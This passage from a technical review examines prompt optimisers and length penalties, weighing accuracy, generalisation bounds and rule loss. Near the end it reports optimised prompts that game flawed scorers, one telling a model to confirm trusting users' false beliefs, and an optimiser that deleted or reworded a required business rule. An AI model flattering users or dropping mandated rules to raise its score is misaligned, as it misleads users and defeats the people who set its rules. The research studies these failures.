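All seven final prompts exceed the stated cap of 1.2 times the seed's length. The prompt for the exam questions has 663 characters, though its limit is 68. The prompt for tweets is only 9 characters over its limit.

For its tests of other models, *ESPO* lists different seed lengths for five of the benchmarks, including 522 characters instead of 57 for the exam questions. If the capped runs started from those seeds, three of the seven capped prompts were within the limit. But the fact-checking and privacy seeds have the same length in both places, and their capped prompts are 12 and 28 times as long as the seeds.

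A cap of 1.2 times the seed cannot explain the final lengths. The limit may instead have applied to each rewrite relative to the prompt it revised. Growth of 20% a rewrite would take the privacy prompt from 67 characters past 1,904 in nineteen rewrites. The request for compactness may also account for much of the effect on length. A similar request, to make only minimal changes, roughly halved the length of PrefPO's prompts. Running GEPA with the cap alone and with the request alone would show which one mattered.

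The test is also unusual because its seeds were deliberately bad, and most developers start from something better. The seed for the privacy task told the model to refuse to answer, and a strict cap of 80 characters would leave room for about a dozen words to replace that instruction. *ESPO* also ran ordinary GEPA from competent seeds, which defined the task, gave the output format and warned of one or two known mistakes. GEPA raised average accuracy from 62.6% to 71.1%, almost exactly what it reached from the bad seeds. *ESPO* gives no prompt lengths for these runs and didn't repeat them with a cap, so it's unclear how much a cap could shorten the results when the starting prompt is good.

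### Why ESPO's prompts are shorter

ESPO has no penalty term, yet its prompts averaged 1,004 characters and 74.67% accuracy. It merges and removes rules, resamples the validation set and breaks ties in favour of shorter prompts. Its accuracy lead persisted across three further runs, which averaged 74.55% against 70.74% for GEPA. It is less clear why its prompts are shorter.

Adding any one of ESPO's three main remedies to GEPA raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 2.3 points but hardly changed prompt length, so a more accurate optimiser doesn't automatically write shorter prompts. *ESPO* also tested the remedies in pairs on the tweets, where they scored between 67.6% and 70.8%, compared with 74.8% for the complete system, but it doesn't report prompt lengths for the pairs. Its claim that brevity needs all three remedies therefore rests on comparing GEPA plus a single remedy with the complete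 system, which also differs from GEPA in other ways.

Resampling shortens prompts less regularly than the earlier figures suggest. For the tweets, ESPO chose the same prompt with five resamples as with one, and the same prompt with thirty as with twenty. Accuracy varied by only a point. The lengths therefore depend on which of a few finished candidates won on one benchmark, so they're weak evidence that resampling favours short prompts in general.

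One of ESPO's four kinds of edit merges rules, and it has a cap: the result must not be longer than the original. On the validation sets, the first prompts written this way averaged 73.3%, compared with 71.5%, 72.2% and 73.7% for the other three kinds. The seeds scored only 31% on the test sets, so if the proposer kept to the cap, prompts no longer than the seeds recovered most of the lost accuracy. That would mean that much of the improvement came from replacing bad text rather than adding text.

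The proposer may not have done as instructed, though, since even the edit meant to remove rules doubled the length of the tweet prompt. *ESPO* does not report the lengths of the first candidates, which could settle this.

With four other models, ESPO's prompts were also shorter and more accurate on average than GEPA's. However, the researchers seem to have reused GEPA's prompts across models, although they describe a new run for each one. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt has exactly 2,845 characters for four different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its ScoNe prompt has 1,948 for the same four. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce such matches. If the prompts were reused, the comparison partly measures how well they transfer between models.

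Shorter prompts didn't always score higher. On fact checking with Qwen3 32B, ESPO's 346-character prompt scored 53.0%, while GEPA's 2,371-character prompt scored 58.2%.

### CAPO at five penalty weights

Measuring how the effect changes with the strength of a cap or penalty requires testing more than one setting. Acharya and colleagues left SPLICE's penalty at zero in every run they reported. Zehle and colleagues tried five penalty weights in CAPO, running each setting three times with Llama-3.3-70B on two tasks with answer keys. At their default weight of 0.05, a prompt as long as the longest starting prompt, including its worked examples, loses 5 percentage points from its score.

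| Penalty weight γ | News topics | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 74.9% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| 0.02 | 89.2% | 74.2% |
| 0.05 | 88.8% | 73.7% |
| 0.1 | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The penalty weight made no clear difference to accuracy. Average maths scores were within 1.6 points of one another, and the standard deviation between runs was more than 3 points for most weights. The news task is a poor test of whether removing text harms accuracy, because the extra text may have added little in the first place. Büssing and colleagues found only limited gains from optimisation on this task, probably because the models were already near their ceiling.

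What the penalty did to length is harder to establish. Zehle and colleagues plot the average length of the whole pool of prompts for each weight. With larger weights it falls during the run and then levels off. But a developer uses only the best prompt, and they give its length for just two of the weights. On news, the best prompt averaged 128 words without the penalty and 110 with the default. On maths, it averaged 297 words without the penalty and 481 with it. (The table of these results appears to have the lengths for the two tasks the wrong way round. The figures here follow the paper's other tables.)

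The penalty shortened the prompts in the pool but did not reliably shorten the winning prompt. The maths result could be chance, since the length of the penalised prompts had a standard deviation of 113 words over only three runs. The penalty may also have been too light to influence the final choice. If the longest starting prompt had 600 words, dropping a 110-word worked example would raise a prompt's score by about 0.9 points at the default weight, which is less than the standard error of its accuracy on the 300 development examples (about 2.5 points).

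CAPO's penalty also falls mostly on worked examples, although these made up only 34 of the 110 words on news. The runs without examples come closest to testing the penalty on rules alone. In those runs, the best prompts averaged 74 words on news and 94 on maths with the penalty, but only 37 and 78 when Zehle and colleagues switched off both the penalty and a procedure called racing.

A penalty should shorten prompts, but racing may explain why they grew. Racing drops weak candidates after a few examples, which saves tokens for further rounds. With examples included, CAPO completed more than 70 rounds on the news task with racing, compared with about 19 without it. CAPO's merging step sometimes joins two prompts end to end, so more rounds give it more chances to lengthen them. If so, growth from the edits outweighed the penalty. The extra rounds still helped on maths, where accuracy was 59.2%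 with racing and the penalty and 50.9% without them.

The value of extra words also depends on the model. In Câmara and colleagues' test on Portuguese film reviews, a 19-token prompt scored two points more than a 12-token one with Gemma-2B. With Sabiazinho, a stronger model, 11-token and 18-token prompts both scored 96%. Both tests are tiny, but a length-penalty weight that suits one model could be wrong for another.

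### Charging for the response while editing the prompt

A penalty on response length can change the prompt as well. Shah, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *CROP*, extend TextGrad by criticising the response for wordiness as well as errors whenever it exceeds a set length. The new criticism asks for a reduction of only a few words at a time and tells the proposer to keep the important reasoning. The proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives both kinds of criticism for a batch of 128 questions and rewrites the prompt. At the end, CROP returns the prompt with the highest value of

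accuracy − λ × (response length / average length of a step-by-step response).

This formula doesn't include the prompt's length. Shah and colleagues argue that length matters little because a fixed prompt can be cached. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 but report results only for 0.2, the value they chose.

The table gives accuracy and average response length in tokens, with Gemini 2.0 Flash answering the questions. All three tasks have answer keys.

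| Prompt | School maths | Counting objects | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 9, 51.2% | 9, 66.4% | 5, 60.4% |
| Think step by step | 198, 95.3% | 101, 96.0% | 541, 65.2% |
| Think step by step, be concise | 121, 96.2% | 59, 96.0% | 301, 65.1% |
| TextGrad | 186, 95.5% | 25, 90.5% | 663, 66.4% |
| CROP | 50, 93.4% | 20, 94.8% | 181, 64.2% |

CROP shortened the step-by-step responses by 67% to 81% and lowered accuracy by between 1.0 and 1.9 points. Shah and colleagues describe this as no degradation, which slightly understates the loss, since accuracy fell on all three tasks. It also fell on all three with a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by about 2 points each time. With Gemini, adding "Be concise" shortened responses by around 40% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The small loss under CROP therefore seems to come from compressing responses further than that,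 and many developers would accept it.

CROP's published prompts grew from 27 words to 47 on maths, from 23 to 75 on counting and from 32 to 80 on logic. TextGrad's prompts, which were optimised without a length penalty, ended at about 160, 50 and 360 words on the same tasks. CROP's prompts were therefore much shorter on maths and logic, even though its penalty applied only to responses.

The content of the logic prompts suggests a reason. TextGrad's tells the model to write out criteria, assess every option against them and then compare the best ones. Each of these steps lengthens the response as well as the prompt, so the criticism about wordiness discourages the proposer from adding them. On counting, CROP's prompt was longer than TextGrad's because it listed things to leave out, such as item names and introductory phrases. (Shah and colleagues print two different CROP prompts for counting,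 so the 75 words may not belong to the one they tested.)

The chosen weight was riskier than the results suggest. On the logic questions at λ = 0.2, answering without reasoning scores 60.2 points after the penalty, while CROP's prompt scores 57.5. Answering without reasoning would score higher at any weight above about 0.12. CROP evidently didn't return a prompt that told the model to skip reasoning, perhaps because the proposer never wrote one.

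When Shah and colleagues used a weaker proposer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to revise the prompts for the counting task, it told the model to give only the answer without any explanation. Prompts of that kind scored 66.4%, about 30 points below step-by-step reasoning. The proposer also cut the reasoning too far when it revised the prompt after every question instead of after every 128. The safety of a penalty depends on which short prompts the search finds, as well as on λ.

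### Compressing a finished prompt

CAPO and CROP penalise length throughout the optimisation. A developer could instead let the prompt grow, then shorten it once it contains the useful rules. The obvious test of this approach would be to compress GEPA's finished prompts and score the shortened versions on unseen examples, but the closest work either starts from other prompts or compresses during the search.

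*Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) uses GEPA itself as the compressor. It starts from a complete set of instructions for an agent, including descriptions of its tools, and edits all the parts together so that text duplicated between them can go. A version that breaks a mandatory rule scores zero. Any other version scores

S − ε × (number of tokens / number of validation examples),

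where S is its score on the validation set and ε sets the price of a token.

If S is an average between 0 and 1, one correct reply among n examples adds 1/n, so the penalty on each token equals the gain from ε correct replies, however large the set is. With ε at 0.01, for instance, 100 extra tokens must bring one more correct reply to offset their penalty. With a fixed weight, the number of correct replies needed rises with the size of the set, as in the earlier SPLICE example. The drawback of the new formula is that the gain in accuracy needed to offset the penalty depends on the size of the set. The same 100 tokens require a gain of 3.3 points with 30 examples but only 0.33 points with 300.

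The score of zero for breaking a mandatory rule is meant to protect instructions that few examples test, such as the shop's rule about smoking batteries. Someone still has to mark such a rule as mandatory.

A compressor can also work without scoring anything. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, applies fixed patterns that shorten common phrases, splits long sentences, removes sentences that share most of their words with others and turns instructions into bullet points. These steps removed 57% of the tokens and improved accuracy by 8.8%. The phrase patterns gave the largest reduction in length, but the bullet points gave the largest gain in accuracy, so much of the improvement may have come from formatting. Word overlap is also an unreliable sign of redundancy, because removing sentences on that basis would delete the shop's useful second copy of the rule about dates.

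GRACE, the optimiser in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), has a separate compression step during the search. In this step, the proposer is asked to rewrite the current prompt compactly and drop instructions that are verbose, ambiguous or unlikely to generalise. Unlike SAGE's generator, the proposer is therefore asked to remove rules, but it still has to predict which ones will generalise.

### Results with a judge

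The tests of capped GEPA, CAPO and CROP all used answer keys, except for the privacy benchmark in *ESPO*, which measures how closely a response matches a reference. A cap that was harmless with an answer key could make replies longer under a judge that favours long replies, because deleting a rule that keeps replies short would both shorten the prompt and raise the judge's score.

*ESPO* includes one small test with a judge. GEPA and ESPO each optimised a prompt for summarising news articles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the resulting summaries of 200 articles, unlabelled and in random order. ESPO's summaries won 58% of the comparisons, tied 22% and lost 20%, although its prompt had only 720 characters and GEPA's had 2,180.

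*ESPO* doesn't report the lengths of the summaries. If ESPO's summaries were longer, the judge's length bias could explain part of the result. If they were shorter, the result is stronger than it looks. The test also can't isolate the effect of prompt length, because the two optimisers it compares differ in many other ways. The test is least informative about repeated selection, where a small length bias can add up. ESPO's diagnosis relies on known correct answers, and *ESPO* leaves for future work a version that learns from a judge's verdicts.

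## What shorter instructions gain and what they lose

The main theoretical argument for short instructions is that their scores are easier to trust. Suppose the shop scores many prompts on 300 conversations and keeps the best. The more prompts it can choose from, the more likely one of them suits those 300 conversations by chance. There are far fewer short prompts than long ones, so a length limit makes a chance fit less likely.

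### An Occam bound

Statisticians express this as an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If the shop picks one prompt in advance and tests it on n conversations, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᴸ prompts of L tokens, so the chance that any of them is that misleading is at most Vᴸ · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

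true error ≤ measured error + √((L · ln V + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

which holds for all the prompts at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a bound of this kind as a baseline for image classifiers.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a δ of 5%, about 46,000 conversations are required for the bound to guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points for the shop's 60-word seed, which has about 80 tokens. The 560-word prompt has about 750 tokens and requires about 430,000 conversations. With only 300 conversations, the bound guarantees a gap below 50 points only for prompts of 12 tokens or fewer.

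The bound is so loose because it allows for every possible sequence of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish that no proposer would write.

### Charging for improbability

A tighter version starts by giving each prompt p a probability P(p), called its prior, before anyone looks at the data. The priors must add up to no more than 1. The term L · ln V then becomes ln(1/P(p)):

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/P(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

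If all Vᴸ prompts have the same prior, this reduces to the first formula. But a language model can supply a much better prior, because it assigns a probability to any text, and that probability is far higher for ordinary sentences than for gibberish. Akinwande and colleagues used such a prior in a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of bound that also covers choosing at random among several prompts. With thousands of examples, their bounds came within a few points of the true error.

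Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, wanted a bound that works with a few hundred examples. They first show the language model a text about the task, which makes sensible prompts more probable. An optimiser can even write that text from part of the data, as long as the bound uses only the rest. If m of the n examples go into choosing the prior, the expected gap between true and measured error is at most

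√(2σ² · E[KL] / (n − m)),

where σ reflects how much the loss varies between examples. KL measures how far the chosen prompts are from the prior, and for a single prompt it equals ln(1/P(p)).

In a test on hate speech detection, an optimiser ran for 200 steps, searching for the prompt with the lowest bound on error instead of the lowest measured error. The table gives ln(1/P) for each prompt and the bound on its error, recalculated as if every prompt had been tested on the same number of examples.

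| Prompt | Text shown first | Cost | Training error | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this input contain hate speech? (hand-written) | none | 39.6 | 20.0% | 82% | 14.5% |
| The same prompt | task description | 26.9 | 17.5% | 64% | 14.5% |
| Is this message hateful or discriminatory? | none | 44.5 | 13.3% | 73% | 14.9% |
| Is this hate speech? | task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 47% | 11.2% |
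| Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No) | optimised text | 28.9 | 13.3% | 59% | 10.4% |
| A 30-word definition, optimised for accuracy alone | task description | 83.3 | 8.7% | 95% | 14.1% |

As the theory predicts, the 30-word prompt had the lowest training error but a higher test error than two shorter prompts. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from one dataset and the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

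Even the best bound, an error of 47%, is barely better than tossing a coin, and it may be too low. Madras and colleagues say that this column assumes 160 examples, but with 160 their formula gives about 61%. It gives 47% only with about 250.

### Improbable text and long text

A prompt's penalty depends on how well the language model can predict it, so the same six-word hand-written prompt has a penalty of 39.6 in one row and 26.9 in the next. Each extra token adds to the penalty, but a predictable token adds very little. With the task description, the penalty per word was 2.8 for the 30-word prompt and 4.4 for the four-word prompt. Ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a penalty of 115, about the same as 41 words at 2.8 each.

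A penalty on word count is therefore a crude substitute for the penalty in the bound. Suppose the shop's optimiser writes a rule that mentions order 48213. A random five-digit number alone adds about 11.5 to the bound's penalty, which discourages exactly the detail that won't help other customers, but it adds only one word to the word count. The second copy of the rule about dates adds almost nothing to the bound's penalty, because a language model can easily predict the rest of the copy once it has begun, but it adds as many words as the first copy did.

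A language model's prior also helps only if good prompts look natural, and they may not. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on sequences from coins that land heads either 20% or 70% of the time. The best prompt for making such a predictor expect the 70% coin is all heads, rather than a sequence with 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.375, so seven heads and three tails give odds of about 340 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. Yet the 70% coin would produce ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time.

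In this example, the best prompt was also as long as the limit allowed. Wenliang and colleagues warn that binary sequences drastically simplify language, but the example still shows that neither brevity nor naturalness guarantees a good prompt.

An Occam bound also limits only the gap between measured and true error. It doesn't imply that a longer prompt is worse, and a developer with fresh data doesn't need it. If the shop tests its final prompt on 300 conversations that weren't used in the search, the same reasoning limits the gap to 7 points, whatever the prompt's length.

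Accidental fit can have causes other than length. In one set of runs on film reviews, the best prompt from Acharya and colleagues' optimiser gained 5.9 points on the validation set but only 0.1 points on the test set. They attribute the gap to repeatedly choosing prompts on the same noisy scores. Shorter prompts might have helped, but so might more validation examples or fewer candidates.

### The case for long instructions

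In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that models work better with long, detailed instructions and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. They also describe two ways optimisers lose useful detail.

Brevity bias is a drift towards short, generic prompts. For example, Shuzheng Gao and colleagues found that optimisers working on prompts for writing software tests kept producing near-identical instructions to create tests that check whether methods behave as expected. Such instructions leave out everything specific to the software being tested.

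Context collapse is a sudden loss of accumulated text when a model rewrites all of it. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that keeps notes on earlier tasks and has a model repeatedly rewrite them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

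The collapse happened once, in a case study. The percentages are consistent with a set of 168 tasks, so the agent solved five more tasks with the long notes than without notes. That difference could easily be luck. The collapse is therefore better evidence that a rewrite can destroy information than that the 18,000 tokens of notes were worth having.

Brevity bias and the growth described in earlier sections can both occur, because a model that has to rewrite a very long text may summarise it instead of adding to it. For example, Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes grew for 60 steps, then collapsed in a single step.

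ACE, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids complete rewrites by storing instructions as a list of short entries. One model attempts the tasks and marks which entries helped or misled it. Another draws lessons from the successes and failures, and a third turns those lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the list and merges those with nearly the same meaning. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it was helpful or harmful.

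The table gives accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model.

| Benchmark | No optimisation | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Financial labels (FiNER) | 70.7% | 73.5% | 78.3% |
| Financial calculations (Formula) | 67.5% | 71.5% | 85.5% |
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 75.2% | 76.4% | 90.2% |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 52.9% |

ACE has a large lead on three benchmarks and almost none on the last. Its design differs from GEPA's in many ways, so length alone can't explain the results. It is more useful to compare ACE with a version that lacks its piecemeal updates. On AppWorld's normal test set, ACE averaged 70.3%, the version without those updates 56.9%, and the unoptimised agent 53.3%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on how ACE updates the text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to avoiding collapse, but they don't give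 the lengths of the two versions.

Raising the length limit did not improve ACE's score on FiNER, which was 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens, 78.4% with 50,000 and 78.3% with 100,000. Either the list rarely reached 10,000 tokens, or the entries that ACE removed weren't needed.

When the researchers made the model that draws lessons write harmful ones at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Harmful lessons at every step lowered it to 66.7%, which is worse than no optimisation. Merely useless bloat may reduce accuracy less than harmful lessons do, at least for a model this capable.

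Longer instructions use more tokens. On AppWorld, an agent with ACE's instructions processed more than twice as much input per task as one with GEPA's prompt. Caching cut ACE's input cost by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1, though a developer could cache GEPA's prompt too.

Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks need only brief instructions and give HotpotQA as an example, but capped GEPA had its only sizeable loss on HotpotQA. The type of task is evidently not a reliable guide to how much of the instructions can be cut.

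### Which rules go first

With perfect measurement, a length penalty keeps a rule only if

f × g > λ × w,

where f is the share of test conversations in which the rule applies, g is how much it raises the score in those conversations, and w is its length in words. At the shop's λ of 0.01 points per word, a 25-word rule costs 0.25 points. Even if the rule turns certain failure into certain success, so that g is 100 points, it has to apply in at least one conversation in 400 to survive. The rule about smoking batteries applies in one in 10,000.

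An optimiser with a length penalty should therefore first delete rules that don't raise the score on the test examples, and deleting the longest ones saves the most. These include useless rules, but also rules for rare cases and many safety rules. For example, an instruction to ignore commands hidden in a customer's message doesn't raise the score if no test message contains such a command. Deleting these rules improves the optimiser's result only if length is penalised.

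Deleting rules by how often they help has the same weakness. When ACE's list exceeds its limit, the system merges or removes old or low-utility entries, and a rule that has never applied looks like one of them.

This is an inference from the arithmetic. A direct test would have to compare the same rules with and without a length penalty, but the closest evidence comes from an experiment that used no penalty.

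### A clause that cost score

Acharya and colleagues added seven clauses to a prompt for rating film reviews, including a format for calling a tool, safety text, rules for the output and one business rule, POLICY-1. POLICY-1 required the model to pass any review that mentions "film" or "movie" to a person instead of rating it. The rule covered 26% of the reviews, and the scorer gave credit only for correct ratings, so a model that always obeyed the rule could score at most 74%.

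They then ran the same optimiser three times under each of four conditions. In one, it couldn't edit the clauses. In another, it could edit them as separate blocks, and in a third, it could edit the whole prompt as a single text. In the remaining condition, it could edit the clauses but was told not to. Compliance is the share of relevant test reviews that the model passed to a person, and the last column counts those reviews as correct answers.

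| Condition | Candidates with POLICY-1 changed | Accuracy the optimiser saw | Compliance | Accuracy with the rule counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses frozen | 0% | 49.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| Separate blocks | 98.2% | 59.8% | 0% | 41.4% |
| Single text | 88.2% | 59.4% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Told not to edit | 72.8% | 58.9% | 1.4% | 40.2% |

When the optimiser could edit the separate blocks, it deleted POLICY-1 from 223 of 336 candidates. Instructing it not to edit prevented every deletion, but it reworded the rule instead, and the model almost never followed the reworded version.

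The other six clauses stayed unchanged in every candidate. None of them lowered the score, and some raised it. This is reassuring about optimisation without a length penalty, but a penalty would reward deleting clauses that don't affect the score. How often an optimiser would delete such clauses is still unknown.

Freezing the text of POLICY-1 preserved only part of its effect. The model complied with the rule on 96.5% of the relevant reviews under the original prompt, but on only 66.8% after the optimiser edited the surrounding text. Acharya and colleagues think that the edited text partly overrode the rule, but they couldn't tell which edits were responsible. The scorer rewarded breaking the rule, and the optimiser could still lower compliance by editing the rest of the prompt. The search didn't favour longer or shorter prompts, so a length penalty can't have caused the drop.

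The experiment covers one task and one model, with a scorer built to conflict with the rule. Real conflicts may be milder.

### Protecting rules

One remedy is to exempt protected clauses from the charge, so that the objective becomes

S − λ × (L − length of protected clauses).

Exempting protected clauses from the length penalty removes the reward for deleting them, but a careless rewrite can still drop them, so the developer should freeze them as well. Once they are frozen, the exemption makes no difference under a fixed penalty per word, because every candidate contains the same clauses and receives the same penalty for them. The exemption still matters under a hard cap. Without it, 150 words of protected text under a 500-word cap leave only 350 words for everything else.

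If a cautious team protects nearly every rule, the length penalty can do little to shorten the instructions. Exempting or freezing a rule also doesn't ensure that the model obeys it, as POLICY-1 showed.

Test cases check the model's behaviour directly. If the shop adds 10 conversations about smoking batteries to its 300, a rule that corrects all 10 raises accuracy by 3.2 points, far more than the 0.25 points deducted for its length. But the optimiser then encounters battery fires in 3% of conversations instead of 0.01%, and may write instructions that fill ordinary replies with fire warnings.

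The shop could avoid this by testing the rare cases separately and rejecting any prompt that fails one. A prompt that the model follows 66.8% of the time would pass 10 such tests only about 2% of the time. Less frequent failures take more tests to catch. A prompt that fails one time in ten would pass all 10 tests about 35% of the time, but would pass 30 tests only about 4% of the time. These tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

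The slowest remedy is to delete a rule only after testing the prompt without it. Testing 20 rules on 300 conversations takes 6,000 extra replies. The deletions have to happen one at a time. If the shop tested each copy of its rule about dates separately, each might look unnecessary because the other was still there, but deleting both would bring back the broken promises. The test will also miss the value of a rule for rare events unless its examples include such events.

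These remedies work best together. Test cases for rare events come first, because the deletion test depends on them. Freezing is a sensible backup for clauses that the shop must keep, such as those the law requires. The shop can then use a length penalty to help choose which of the remaining rules to try deleting.

### Instructions that people can read

Another advantage of short instructions, which no accuracy score measures, is that a person can check them. At 240 words a minute, the shop's 560-word prompt takes just over two minutes to read, while the 12,000-token prompt in *SAGE* would take about 37.

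Optimised prompts can exploit flaws in the scorer, as TextGrad's did. When a model learns this kind of reward hacking through reinforcement learning, the strategy is hidden in its weights. Biddulph and Carroll instead used GEPA to optimise prompts on tasks with deliberately flawed scorers, and found that the prompts usually described the trick in plain English. In one task, the scorer rewarded agreement with the false beliefs of trusting users. An optimised prompt told the model to look up whether a user had trusted it before, then confirm the belief if so and debunk it if not.

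Removing such passages reduced the hacking and generally improved the model's real performance, though leftover sentences sometimes still encouraged the behaviour indirectly.

The trick was easier to see once Biddulph and Carroll had cut the parts of the prompt that didn't contribute to the reward. The trick itself survived the cuts because it did contribute. A length penalty would presumably also make the prompt easier to check while keeping the trick. But it might remove an honest warning to users that didn't add to the reward, making the prompt more dangerous to use unchecked.

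A heavy penalty per word could also make instructions harder to read by encouraging abbreviations and dropped explanations. A penalty on improbable text would discourage cryptic wording, because language models assign it low probability. Long instructions can also be easy to check if they consist of short, separate entries like ACE's, each with a record of when it helped, because a maintainer could look up the rule about batteries without reading the rest.
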